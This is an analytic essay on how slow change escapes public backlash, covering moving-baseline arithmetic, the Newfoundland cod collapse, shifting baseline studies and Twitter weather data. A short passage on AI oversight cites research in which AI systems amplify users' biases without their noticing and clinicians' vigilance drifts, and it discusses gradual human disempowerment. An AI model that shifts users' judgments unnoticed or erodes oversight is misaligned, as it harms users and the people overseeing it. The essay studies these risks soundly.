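# Gradual change that never triggers backlash, and the limits of public disapproval as a safeguard

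## How disapproval protects people, and why slow change might escape it

Public disapproval works as a safeguard if people notice a harmful change, object to it and force a correction in time. Elections, consumer boycotts, complaints procedures and much journalism depend on this. People force the correction through backlash, which is open, shared opposition strong enough to penalize whoever made the change. Officials and companies often hold back because they expect a backlash, so none occurs.

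Slow change might get past this safeguard. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, the geographer Jared Diamond describes "creeping normalcy" (more often called creeping normality), in which a situation gets worse so slightly each year that people's idea of normal gets worse with it. A change that would cause mass protests if it came overnight might cause none if it came in thirty small steps. Many people believe this happens, but how often and under what conditions is less clear.

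### Five links

Disapproval can correct a harm only if five things happen. People must notice the change, judge it bad compared with some other state of affairs (the baseline), learn that others agree, act together, and act while someone can still reverse the change. The safeguard fails if any one of these steps fails, so it can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five succeed about six times in ten.

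A trend is hard to notice when it is smaller than the yearly fluctuations. Diamond's main example is global warming. One summer may be three degrees warmer than the last and a later one four degrees cooler, so an average rise of a fraction of a degree per year is hard to see. Diamond thinks the medieval Greenlanders, whose climate was cooling, and the Maya of the Yucatán, whose climate was drying, had the same trouble.

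The way a trend is presented also affects how much change people see. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes an experiment in which more than 700 people looked at the winter history of a fictional town, either as a plot of temperatures or as a record of whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched the strength of the two trends, but people who saw the lake record thought that climate change had affected the town more, and even that the temperature had changed more. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, according to the study's abstract in the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Perceived impact of climate change by NOMIS researchers* (2025). In a follow-up with about 400 people, those who saw the lake record more often reported a sudden shift in the data. The researchers call this shift an illusion and suspect it explains the result. If so, people were responding to an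 apparent jump, though how they read a chart in a few minutes is only a rough guide to what they notice over decades.

When people notice a change, whether they mind it depends on the baseline they compare it with. A baseline drawn from recent experience moves with the change it should measure, while a fixed one, such as a written record from a certain date, does not. Creeping normality is a failure at this second link, between noticing and minding. So is what ecologists call shifting baseline syndrome, in which people lower their standard for what is normal as they lose memory or knowledge of earlier conditions.

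The third link, learning that others agree, most troubled a German philologist whose recollections of life after 1933 appear in Milton Mayer's *They Thought They Were Free* (1955). When he voiced his fears in private, colleagues told him that things were not so bad, or that he was an alarmist. He could not prove them wrong, because each measure was only a little worse than the one before and nobody could show where they were leading. A sudden outrage would have provoked visible reactions, and he could have learned from them what other people thought.

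A 1968 experiment suggests that other people's silence can keep someone from raising an alarm. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke seep slowly into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. According to Themantic Education's *Key Studies*, people who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, and groups of three reported it 38% of the time. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, the figure dropped to 10%. The comparison varied who else was in the room but not how fast the smoke entered, so it supports the third link but doesn't show that slowness breaks it.

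People need an occasion to act together, and a shock provides one by giving everyone the same reason to move on the same day. The philologist and his friends were waiting for "one great shocking occasion" on which thousands would join them, but it never came. Slow change crosses different people's limits in different years, so at any given moment few people have had enough. Diamond points to another obstacle, which exists at any speed of change. The people who gain from a harmful practice tend to be few and to gain a lot, while the losses are spread across many people who each have little to gain by fighting. When the harm comes in small steps, each person loses even less at each step.

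Disapproval also has to come before a deadline. Until 1971, Diamond recounts, mining companies in Montana dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers and ponds. The state then passed a law that made them clean up, but the companies found that they could extract the ore and declare bankruptcy before paying for the cleanup. The objectors had won, but the public still paid billions of dollars. In Mayer's account, the deadline was the war, after which even a lack of enthusiasm could bring punishment. Lock-in is a less violent kind of deadline. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), describes it as the process by which sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate make an early choice hard to undo. Once a country has laid its railway track, for example, a better gauge is of little use. Slowness can help here, since a slow harm leaves more years in which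 to act. It hurts only if it delays the alarm by more than the time gained.

Mayer's philologist may not be a fully reliable witness. He was looking back in shame and had a motive to believe that nobody in his position could have seen more. He also lived under a regime that terrorized its opponents, so gradualness was not the only thing that kept people from resisting.

### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

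The second link is simple enough to put into numbers. Suppose conditions worsen by r every year, and people compare the present with the average of the last N years. Last year was better than the present by r, the year before by 2r, and so on back to Nr. The average of r, 2r, …, Nr is

r(N + 1)/2,

and that is the gap people perceive. The number of years that the change has been running does not appear in it. Once the change has lasted N years the gap stops growing, however large the total becomes.

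Take r = 1 and N = 5, with stable conditions before year one:

| Year | Total worsening since the start | Average of the previous five years | Gap people perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 | 30 | 27 | 3 |

Suppose people object once the gap reaches 5. They never object, although they would in year five if they kept comparing current conditions with the starting ones.

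If T is the alarm level, the perceived gap stays below T, and the change goes unnoticed, as long as r is smaller than 2T/(N + 1). In the example, this limit is 10/6, or about 1.67 a year. A change of 2 a year sets off the alarm in year four, when the total is only 8. Cumulative drift is a large total made of steps too small to cause alarm, such as a change of 1 a year that eventually reaches 30 or 300.

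A longer memory lowers the critical speed but doesn't eliminate it. With N = 30, it falls to about 0.32 a year, and people would notice the change shown in the table in year six. A short memory also limits how long people stay angry about sudden changes. If conditions worsen by 10 overnight and stay there, a five-year average gives gaps of 10, 8, 6 and 4 in successive years. People are alarmed for three years and then stop, though nothing has improved, so opponents who need four years to organize are too late.

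Gradual change can still trigger backlash when conditions fluctuate. If random variation with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the trend in the table, an unusually bad year pushes the perceived gap past 5 about once in thirty years. People might then notice the trend, or they might see only a bad year.

The model treats people as if they computed five-year averages. Real people remember vivid events from long ago, talk to their grandparents and look things up. The simplification is useful because it isolates one assumption, that people judge by recent experience. Under that assumption, they respond to the speed of a change and hardly at all to its total.

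### The opposing hypothesis

The alternative is that people respond to the total harm and object once it is large enough, however gradually it accumulated. In that case, spreading the same harm over a longer time would delay opposition but not weaken it. If people instead use a moving baseline, slower change would weaken opposition and, below some speed, prevent it.

The popular image for the first hypothesis is a frog that leaps out of boiling water but stays in slowly heated water until it dies. In *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020) warmed bullfrogs in an open container at between 0.17 and 0.87 °C a minute. At every heating rate, the fully hydrated frogs, fifteen in all, left when their body temperature reached about 36 °C, roughly one degree below the point at which heat disables them. Eight of fifteen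 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died. Some nineteenth-century experimenters who used even slower heating also reported frogs that never tried to escape.

For human institutions, the best-developed version of the level hypothesis comes from political science. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) found that yearly percentage changes in categories of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003 included far more tiny changes and far more enormous ones than a normal, bell-shaped distribution would. The changes should follow a normal distribution if governments only ever make small adjustments to last year's figure, in response to many unrelated pressures. Other researchers found the same pattern in British, German and Danish budgets. Jones and Baumgartner explain it by attention. Governments ignore most signals most of the time, until something makes one impossible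 to ignore. Their example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Policy makers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant until photographs came out.

In a set of slides, Baumgartner writes a preliminary version of the idea as a rule. The response to this year's signal, of strength S, is weak (λS) until S plus the accumulated past signals exceeds a threshold C, and strong (βS) from then on. If C is 5 and the signal is 1 every year, as in the slow change from the table, the strong response begins in year six. Past signals add up under this rule, whereas a moving average absorbs them into the baseline, and this difference accounts for nearly all of the disagreement between the two hypotheses.

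The budget data show that governments act in bursts, but not that the bursts respond to accumulated harm. The data would also miss a drift that nobody ever corrected, because it would produce no burst. Abu Ghraib is an awkward example for a pure level theory too, since people changed their minds after seeing the pictures, not after a further rise in abuse. Jedlička offers historical support instead. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, as did farm labourers in 1830–1834, and Jedlička takes this as a sign that people do not drift quietly into a new technological order. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. Late objection, however firm, protects people only if the fifth link still holds by then.

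Which hypothesis is nearer the truth matters for artificial intelligence because much of its oversight assumes that people will object in time. Companies release a system, watch for complaints and adjust, and legislators act when the public is worried. But people may not notice a problem or recognize it as one. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites work by Glickman and Sharot in which small errors of judgment grew into larger biases over repeated exchanges with an AI system, and participants did not realize that the AI was contributing. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that the industry has no mature safety standard to measure itself against, so its current practice becomes the baseline. Some researchers go further and propose gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state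 as AI replaces them step by step. Jedlička objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, above all organized opposition.

### Three situations that look alike from outside

A lack of protest does not by itself count for either hypothesis, because people may stay quiet for quite different reasons.

People may not protest against a gradual harm because they haven't noticed it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes clinicians who plan radiation treatment for cancer with the help of an AI system. In routine cases they came to check its plans less rigorously, which the paper calls "vigilance drift", and after regular use they less often sensed that something was wrong. This evidence comes from the clinicians' own reports, so at least some of them did eventually notice.

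People may have noticed the change and put up with it. Diamond thinks the most common failure may be that a society perceives a problem and doesn't even try to solve it. Mayer's philologist seems to be an example. He insisted that living through the process made it impossible to see, but he also said that men like him "sensed better" than their neighbours and grew more uneasy with each step. His account sounds more like a failure of the third and fourth links than of the first.

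Or they may have considered the change and decided they approve of it. Societies do revise their norms for good reasons, and a fixed baseline flags these revisions as strongly as a real decline. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates one harm of holding on to past values. In its simulations, AI assistants anchor users to the values they used to hold. Institutions adapt to the population's average values, so anchored users slow that adaptation, and the slower institutions in turn hold back the users. The paper calls this a "double stagnation effect".

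In principle, showing people how things were before and giving them a safe way to object can distinguish the three. People who had not noticed the change will be surprised, then angry. People who were putting up with the harm will learn nothing new, but they will object. People who approve will choose to keep what they have. This approval is the hardest response to trust, because slow change can also alter the standards people judge it by. The philologist recalled living more comfortably every day "with new morals, new principles", and if asked partway through, he might have said that he approved. A better question is whether people in his position would have accepted the whole change in one step at the start, had they known everything it included.

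## Fish stocks and birds: how people forget what was normal

The best-known account of a baseline that moves with decline comes from fisheries science. In a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as the baseline and judges later changes against it. Stocks have shrunk further by the time the next generation starts work, and that generation takes the smaller stocks as its baseline. The baseline therefore moves once per career rather than a little every year. Even if every scientist remembered a whole career accurately, the profession would still lose sight of most of the decline.

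Pauly wrote the essay quickly to fill a gap in a journal after another author failed to deliver, as he recalls in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*. In it he named a problem but did not measure how common it was. Other writers have since used the idea to explain one of the worst fishery collapses on record, and researchers have looked for the syndrome among fishers, farmers and birdwatchers.

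### The collapse of the Newfoundland cod

In 1992 the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, which put 30,000 fishers out of work, according to Edge's *Shifting Baseline Syndrome*. Edge names factory fishing and inadequate oversight among the causes, but says that much of what went wrong was "aided and abetted by treating each step toward disaster as normal". The history of the fishery only weakly supports this explanation.

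*Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) went to the fisheries minister two years before the closure. In the century before 1950, boats had landed about 250,000 tons of cod a year without any obvious decline in the stock. Then fleets of powerful trawlers arrived from Europe, and the catch reached about 800,000 tons in 1968. The stock collapsed, and inshore landings fell lower than in any previous century on record. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast and set out to rebuild the stock until it could again support historical catches. Officials therefore had a fixed baseline. They knew roughly what the stock had once yielded and that it was depleted.

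They misjudged how heavily the stock was being fished at the time. The plan was to catch about 20% of the fishable stock each year. By late 1988, better methods and two more years of data showed that fishing mortality had been at least double the planned rate ever since 1977. Biologists express this rate as a number F. If nothing else killed the fish, fishing would kill a fraction 1 − e^(−F) of them in a year. Harris's panel put F at 0.45 or higher (36% or more). It urged an immediate cut to 0.30 (26%), and then to 0.20 (18%) as soon as possible.

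The error went unnoticed for so long partly because the stock kept growing until at least 1984. Several large generations of young fish had outweighed the heavy fishing, so the plan seemed to be working. Scientists also used the catch rates of commercial boats to judge the size of the stock. Those rates can stay high while the stock shrinks, because trawlers seek out the places where cod gather to spawn and their equipment improves. It is less certain how much the reliance on catch rates contributed to the collapse. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* warns that nobody had checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the available data.

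Some inshore fishermen did notice, and they were openly and increasingly sceptical of the official figures. Harris thought scientists might have treated this as a warning if they had been less committed to the belief that their strategy was working. The first two links of the safeguard therefore held, at least among inshore fishermen, who saw that something was wrong and said so. But the people who could have reduced the catch did not believe them.

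Canada also had money at stake. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) describes how the country subsidized its own new trawler fleet after 1977, which took over from the foreign boats. Chisholm, in a paper from Memorial University in Newfoundland, argues that politicians exploited weak science and deliberately misread the stock assessments to pursue social and economic aims. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, concluded that excessive fishing was the only significant biological cause of the collapse. Others give more weight to the extreme cold of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

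The speed of the collapses is another reason to doubt that forgetting did much of the damage. The first took less than ten years from the record catch, and the second took only a few years in the early 1990s. One person could have watched both within a single career. Pauly's mechanism requires a decline slow enough for people who remember the earlier state to retire.

Forgetting may have played a smaller part. Stock assessors in the 1980s had only short runs of data, and they were measuring growth from the very low level of the 1970s, which may have made a modest recovery look like a triumph. Schijns and colleagues show how much the starting date can matter. They reconstructed catches back to 1508 and fitted a standard model in which a stock of size B grows each year by

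rB(1 − B/k),

where r is the natural rate of increase and k is the largest stock that the sea can support. Growth is fastest when B is half of k, so k/2 is the stock size that allows the largest sustainable catch. With all the data from 1508 to 2019, the estimate of k was 6.0 million tonnes. With data from 1970 onwards it was 3.0 million. A scientist who started in 1970 would therefore aim for a stock of 1.5 million tonnes instead of 3.0 million.

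The ranges of the two estimates overlap (4.0 to 8.9 million tonnes and 2.0 to 4.4 million), and the sea may support fewer cod than it used to. Even if the gap is real, it mainly matters for how far people try to rebuild a stock after a collapse, and does much less to explain why this one collapsed.

### Redefining a healthy stock

The recovery is a clearer case of a moving baseline, though opponents noticed it at once. In 2010 Canadian scientists set a limit below which the northern cod stock is suffering serious harm. They used the average total weight of spawning fish in the 1980s, the last decade in which the stock had produced a reasonable number of young. In 2023 the fisheries department changed the limit to 40% of the spawning stock that would allow the largest sustainable catch. By the new standard, the cod had been out of the "critical zone" below the limit since 2016. Yet the spawning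 stock had not grown since that year, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024). The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, and in 2025 the department set the lower boundary of the "healthy zone" at 80% of the spawning stock that would allow the largest sustainable catch.

That quantity changes with how many cod die of natural causes, how fast they grow and which sizes the boats catch. If more cod start dying of hunger, the calculated stock gets smaller, the limit falls with it, and the same weight of fish in the sea gets a better rating. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges the problem in its *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). With each assessment, the perceived state of the stock has tended to improve by more than the change in its weight would justify.

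Regular (2025), one of the department's own scientists, had advised against the switch in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, recommending a limit based on how many young fish the stock produces. Across three versions of the model, that limit varied by 48,000 tonnes, while the alternative varied by about 260,000. The estimated stock size that gives the largest sustainable catch could change even more, by about a million tonnes, depending on which years were averaged.

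Letting the limit move may be reasonable. If the sea has changed permanently, the stock may be unable to return to its 1980s level, and a limit based on that level would needlessly keep people from fishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and have never returned to their earlier numbers. Canadian guidelines conflict on this point, since scientists are supposed to use prevailing conditions but also as long a record as possible.

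Sources disagree about how far the limit fell. The campaign group Oceana Canada puts the old one at around 790,000 tonnes in *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod*, so the 2026 spawning stock of about 540,000 tonnes would still count as critical. The department's 2024 assessment describes the old limit as about 40% higher than the new one, which would put it near 385,000 tonnes, well below the present stock. Older official figures support Oceana's estimate. Schijns and colleagues cite a departmental update for 2020 that put the stock at 48% of the limit. The 2024 assessment estimates the 2020 spawning stock at 414,000 tonnes, which implies a limit of more than 800,000 tonnes.

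Oceana Canada says the definition changed and the cod did not recover. That was a fair description when the fishery reopened in 2024, but the department estimates that the spawning stock grew from 338,000 tonnes that year to 542,000 in 2026.

The old limit was in print, so nobody in this dispute had to rely on memory. Days after the department defined the healthy zone, Oceans North pointed out in *New DFO definitions don't mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) that the new "healthy" line was 270,000 tonnes below the old "critical" one. But many fishers wanted the change. Their union, FFAW-Unifor, had campaigned for a new model and a new limit for several years, according to its *Turning the Tide* (2023). The written baseline let the objectors make their case, but they didn't win. Oceans North (2026) had asked the department to hold removals from all sources at 42,867 tonnes, and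 in June 2026 the department raised the commercial quota to 59,000 tonnes.

### Testing for forgetting

*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two ways in which knowledge of the past can disappear. In generational amnesia, older people remember earlier conditions but don't tell younger people, who never learn that things were different. In personal amnesia, people lived through the change but have updated their idea of normal and believe that things were always like this.

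They also proposed a test with two conditions: the environment must really have changed, and researchers must compare what people perceive with independent data, such as bird counts. Without these checks, a difference between old and young people's perceptions proves little, because older people may be describing a golden age that never existed. If both conditions hold and perceptions still differ with age or experience, generational amnesia is a reasonable explanation. Personal amnesia is a reasonable explanation if people wrongly believe that conditions earlier in their own lives were the same as today's.

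Papworth and colleagues tested this in Yorkshire, in northern England, by asking 50 people to name the three most common bird species at the time and 20 years earlier. Eighteen of them (36%) named the same three for both dates, and the other 64% reported some change. The unchanged answers are consistent with personal amnesia, but 18 people is a small group. A list of three species is also a coarse measure, because someone could notice a large decline in sparrows and still rank them among the most common birds in both years.

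In a larger and more often cited survey, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Old fishers named about five times as many depleted species as young ones. Some had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realized that large fish had once been common.

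But much of this gap would exist even if nobody had forgotten anything. Someone who has fished for fifty years has had more time than someone who has fished for five to see species disappear and to land an unusually large catch. The catches are also reported from memory, and fishers have a reputation for exaggerating. The last finding is the most informative because it concerns what young people believe about a time before their own.

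Similar beliefs turned up in Arraial do Cabo, on the coast of Brazil. In *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of older beach-net fishermen regarded one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. The beginners had noticed that there were few sharks, but they had no reason to object to a shortage they took to be natural. *Fishers' Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas*, a more recent study from northeastern Brazil, cautions that people can know the same facts and judge them differently, so a difference in perception doesn't always mean that someone lacks knowledge.

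A British survey comes closest to meeting both of Papworth's conditions. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked 330 people how the numbers of ten bird species had changed and compared the answers with long-term monitoring data. Older people's answers agreed better with the data, so the age difference is hard to dismiss as nostalgia. Older people were also more likely to see a need for conservation action for three declining species. This is some of the best evidence that a lower baseline makes people less likely to object to a decline, as well as less aware of it. But the survey didn't measure behaviour, and people can say a bird needs help without doing anything to help it.

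### What 73 studies show

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, which contained 77 measures of how people perceived their environment. Thirteen measures gave unclear or conflicting results. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the other 64 (86%), and younger people did in nine. If age made no difference and each result were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would be extremely unlikely.

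The studies were too varied for the usual method of averaging effect sizes, so Soga and Gaston counted votes. Each measure got one vote for the direction of the difference it found, regardless of how many people were studied, how large the difference was, or whether it was statistically significant. A vote count can show that a pattern is common but not that it is strong. The gap between generations exceeded 70% in some studies and was close to zero in others.

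The studies scored an average of only 2.0 out of 5 on a standard quality scale, and only half accounted for any other factor, such as gender, that might explain a difference between age groups. Most of the measures came from people who live off the land or sea, and African farmers' views of the climate were especially common. Very few came from city dwellers or policymakers, whose disapproval matters a great deal to governments.

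Publication bias has probably inflated the 86%, but it is unlikely to have created the whole pattern. In fisheries, where the idea began, researchers often set out to find an age difference, and those who found none may not have published. The fisheries-dominated group of studies is also the most one-sided, with 22 of 23 classifiable measures in the expected direction, compared with 24 of 31 for climate change. Still, 46 results in the opposite direction would have to be missing for the overall count to be even.

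A more basic problem is what the studies measured. Some asked people what conditions they considered normal. Others asked how much change they had seen, which Soga and Gaston acknowledge is a more indirect measure. Suppose fish stocks fall steadily for forty years. A fisher with forty years' experience will report a large decline, and one with five years' experience will report a small one. Both are right, and the newer fisher may know that catches used to be better, but the difference between their answers still counts as evidence of shifting baseline syndrome.

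All the studies also questioned people only once, so they can't show whether a population's baseline falls over time or the generations differ for some other reason. Most also lacked records of past conditions, so Soga and Gaston could not check whether older people remembered correctly. They think false memories are unlikely to explain much, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. This is a reasonable argument that older people remember the direction of change correctly, but people can exaggerate a real decline.

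### Less drift among people who use records

The results that fit the theory worst come from people who work with written records. Interviewers in England asked 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds how abundant each of six species was at the time, how abundant it had been at its peak, and how abundant it should be. Experience had no significant effect on their answers. A sample of 44 could easily miss a small effect, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might detect would be too small to matter much in practice. Experience did affect how urgently people thought a species needed conservation, though not in a consistent direction. The answers showed a sign of generational amnesia for only one species, and its baseline seemed to have risen.

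This directly challenges Pauly, whose essay was about professionals. It also contrasts with the survey by Jones and colleagues, in which age did make a difference among the general public. The most likely reason is that bird managers can look up old counts and do not have to depend on what they saw when they were young.

Newspapers show something similar. In *Shifting headlines?*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2019) collected 267 English-language articles from 1869 to 2015 about the catch of a "giant", "monster" or otherwise huge fish. They divided each fish's size by the largest size recorded for its species. If journalists' idea of a huge fish had shrunk along with the fish in the sea, the fish that made headlines should have got smaller too.

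Fish in the news mostly did not get smaller over time relative to the records for their species. On average, they were 72% as long as the longest on record. Relative length declined only among the largest of these fish, and relative weight showed no significant overall change. Ocean-going sharks and the big game fish that anglers pursue showed no decline in length. The decline was clearest among rare giants such as whale sharks and manta rays, though only 23 specimens were measured. Even a small whale shark is enormous, so a reporter may never ask how it compares with other whale sharks.

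Francis and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak trend. Better boats and equipment may let people reach the last very large fish, and phones and the internet may bring more large catches to reporters' attention. They favour the third explanation, that journalists check a catch against written sources, which don't change as fish get smaller. However, the study didn't observe journalists doing this, and more than half of the articles date from 2000 or later, so it can't rule out the effect of the internet. Steady standards can also mislead readers, because someone who keeps reading about monster fish may conclude that the sea is still full of them.

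If records keep baselines from shifting, showing them to people should help. McClenachan and Neal cite research in which people who consulted historical data set higher targets for fisheries and endangered species. People who believed there had been long-term change also said they would pay more for conservation. Soga and Gaston are less hopeful about information on its own, because its effects are often small and brief. They would rather restore some places, even small ones, so that people can see what other places have lost.

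## Unusual weather: people stop remarking on it while it still harms them

In Pauly's account of fisheries, the baseline moves when one generation of scientists replaces another, but with weather it seems to move in about five years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter posts to see which temperatures Americans thought worth mentioning. They also checked whether the same temperatures worsened people's moods, to compare how much people remarked on a harm with how much they suffered from it.

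### Five years to normal

The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of weather words to identify the tweets about weather. For each county and each week of the year, they compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that week.

The method relies on uneven changes in temperature. Late March in one county might be two degrees warmer than in the 1980s while late November has barely changed, and another county might show the opposite. If people judged the weather against the distant past, a given departure from the 1980s average would provoke as much comment in one place as in another. If they judged it by recent experience, they would comment less where such weather had recently been common.

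The model estimates how the number of weather tweets in a week depends on that week's temperature and on temperatures at the same time of year over the previous 15 years. It adjusts for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties. It also adjusts for nationwide year-to-year changes in weather talk, so a general loss of interest can't explain the result.

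People commented on the weather most when cold weather was colder than usual or hot weather was hotter. At first, they commented more than usual during a cold week 3 °C below the 1980s average. They commented less if similar cold had occurred two to eight years earlier, and after more than five such years in a row they stopped remarking on it. People's idea of "normal" weather is therefore roughly the weather of two to eight years ago, especially two to four years ago.

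People stopped remarking on hot, humid weather even faster, though this estimate is less certain because it rests on less data. In an analysis that also included hot, dry places, heat had a smaller effect on how much people commented, and the margins of error were large. The best evidence that people get used to unusual weather therefore comes from cold weather.

### Silence without relief

People might stop commenting on unusual weather because they have adapted, say with warmer coats or air conditioning, and it no longer bothers them much. Or they might have come to expect the weather but still suffer from it, in which case their silence would not be good news.

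To tell these apart, Moore and colleagues scored the emotional tone of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme cold and humid heat made the tone more negative, and still did so after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped talking about the temperature. Anyone tracking the harm by the volume of comment would have wrongly concluded that it had ended.

The tone of tweets only roughly measures how people feel, and failing to find adaptation doesn't show that there was none. Still, other evidence points the same way. *A 43-Million-Person Investigation into Weather and Expressed Sentiment in a Changing Climate* (Wang, Obradovich and Zheng, 2020) found no substantial sign that air conditioning protected the mood of Chinese social media users in summer. Centralized winter heating did make people more resilient to cold, so adaptation is possible with the right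 infrastructure. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* cites research that found no adaptation to rising temperatures in suicide rates or visits to emergency departments. These harms are more serious than negative tweets, and measuring them doesn't depend on what people choose to post.

### A century of nearly normal weather

The moving baseline in the Twitter study is a weighted average. If T is the temperature in a given year and w₂ to w₈ are weights that add up to 1, the baseline in year y is

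B(y) = w₂T(y − 2) + w₃T(y − 3) + … + w₈T(y − 8).

Steady change produces a constant gap, as in the earlier five-year example. Here, the gap equals the yearly warming times the average age of the weather in the baseline. That age must be between two and eight years. If the climate warms by 5 °C in a century, or 0.05 °C a year, people perceive a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 °C.

Moore and colleagues applied their estimated weights to 40 simulations of the US climate up to 2100. The simulations assumed RCP 8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions stay very high. Temperatures rose far above the fixed 1981–2010 average but stayed only slightly above the moving baseline. On average, 26% of years were cooler than people would have expected.

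The researchers describe the perceived warming as "not clearly distinguishable from zero". That is fair for a single year but less so for a long run of years. Without any warming, about half of all years would be cooler than expected, so 26% is a noticeable shortage. Someone who kept count would find that about three years in four were warmer than expected, but the projection assumes that most people don't keep count.

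RCP 8.5 now looks too pessimistic. Moore (2022) wrote in *How to model society's response to climate change* that warming of 4 to 5 °C by 2100 was increasingly unlikely. This strengthens the argument about perception, because the perceived gap depends on the speed of warming. A slower rise would do less harm but would also be harder to notice.

Other assumptions are more questionable. The weights come from the cold-weather data because those estimates were more precise and implied slower adjustment. That was the cautious choice, but it bases a forecast of how people will get used to warming on how they got used to cold. Late in the century, temperatures in this scenario would go beyond anything in the data, perhaps past the point where the human body can cope. The study also covers only average temperatures, and people may never get used to floods and wildfires in the same way.

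### Frozen or not frozen

Gradual warming that is hard to see on a thermometer might be easier to see in another measure. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports the lake experiment described earlier, which compared a record of frozen winters with a temperature curve. SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the ratings. On a ten-point scale, people who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the fictional town at 7.5, and those who saw the temperature curve rated it at 6.6. When the experiment used real data from five lakes, a further 235 people gave average ratings of 7.8 with the lake records and 6.7 with the temperature curves.

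The idea came from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. According to Princeton University (2021), the lake was almost certain to freeze hard enough for skating each winter in the late 1960s, but by 2021 the chance had dropped to about 20%.

A made-up example shows how a slow rise in temperature can produce such a stark record. Suppose a town's average winter temperature varies around its long-run mean with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the lake freezes in any winter that averages below 0 °C.

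| Long-run average winter temperature | Share of winters in which the lake freezes |
|---|---|
| −4 °C | 98% |
| −2 °C | 84% |
| 0 °C | 50% |
| +2 °C | 16% |

The lake record changes from almost all frozen winters to mostly open ones, even though each 2 °C step on a temperature curve is no larger than an ordinary difference between one winter and the next. People's idea of a mild winter can also drift over the decades, but water still freezes at the same temperature, so a frozen lake was as easy to recognize in 2019 as in 1939.

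The sudden shift that people see in such a record is partly an illusion. In the example, the chance of freezing falls a little with every fraction of a degree of warming, and the climate doesn't switch from one state to another in any single year. But the record shows only whether the lake froze each winter. Chance also produces runs of frozen or open winters, and people read the end of a run as a turning point. In the follow-up experiment, 73% of those who saw the lake record perceived a turning point, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature curve. In both groups, people who perceived one rated the impact of climate change higher. The impression has some basis, because freezing becomes rarer at an uneven pace. In the table, the first two degrees of warming reduce the chance of freezing by 14 percentage points and the next two by 34.

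Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist that "we are not hoodwinking people", since both charts represent the same warming. That is true of the data, but the rating scale has no right answer, so nobody can say whether 7.5 is more accurate than 6.6. People may care more about losing a place to skate than about a line on a graph, and *Informing the Boiling Frog* acknowledges that emotional connection could explain part of the difference in ratings.

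The temperature curve also got a fairly strong response, at 6.6 out of 10. Both charts let people compare the winters of 1939 with those of 2019, which they couldn't do from recent memory. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of written record, and both may differ more from everyday experience than from each other.

A yes-or-no measure is also useful only for a while. The lake record doesn't register warming until winters come close to the threshold, and it can't register further warming once the lake has stopped freezing. Whole classes of Princeton students have graduated without skating on Lake Carnegie, and an unfrozen lake may seem normal to them.

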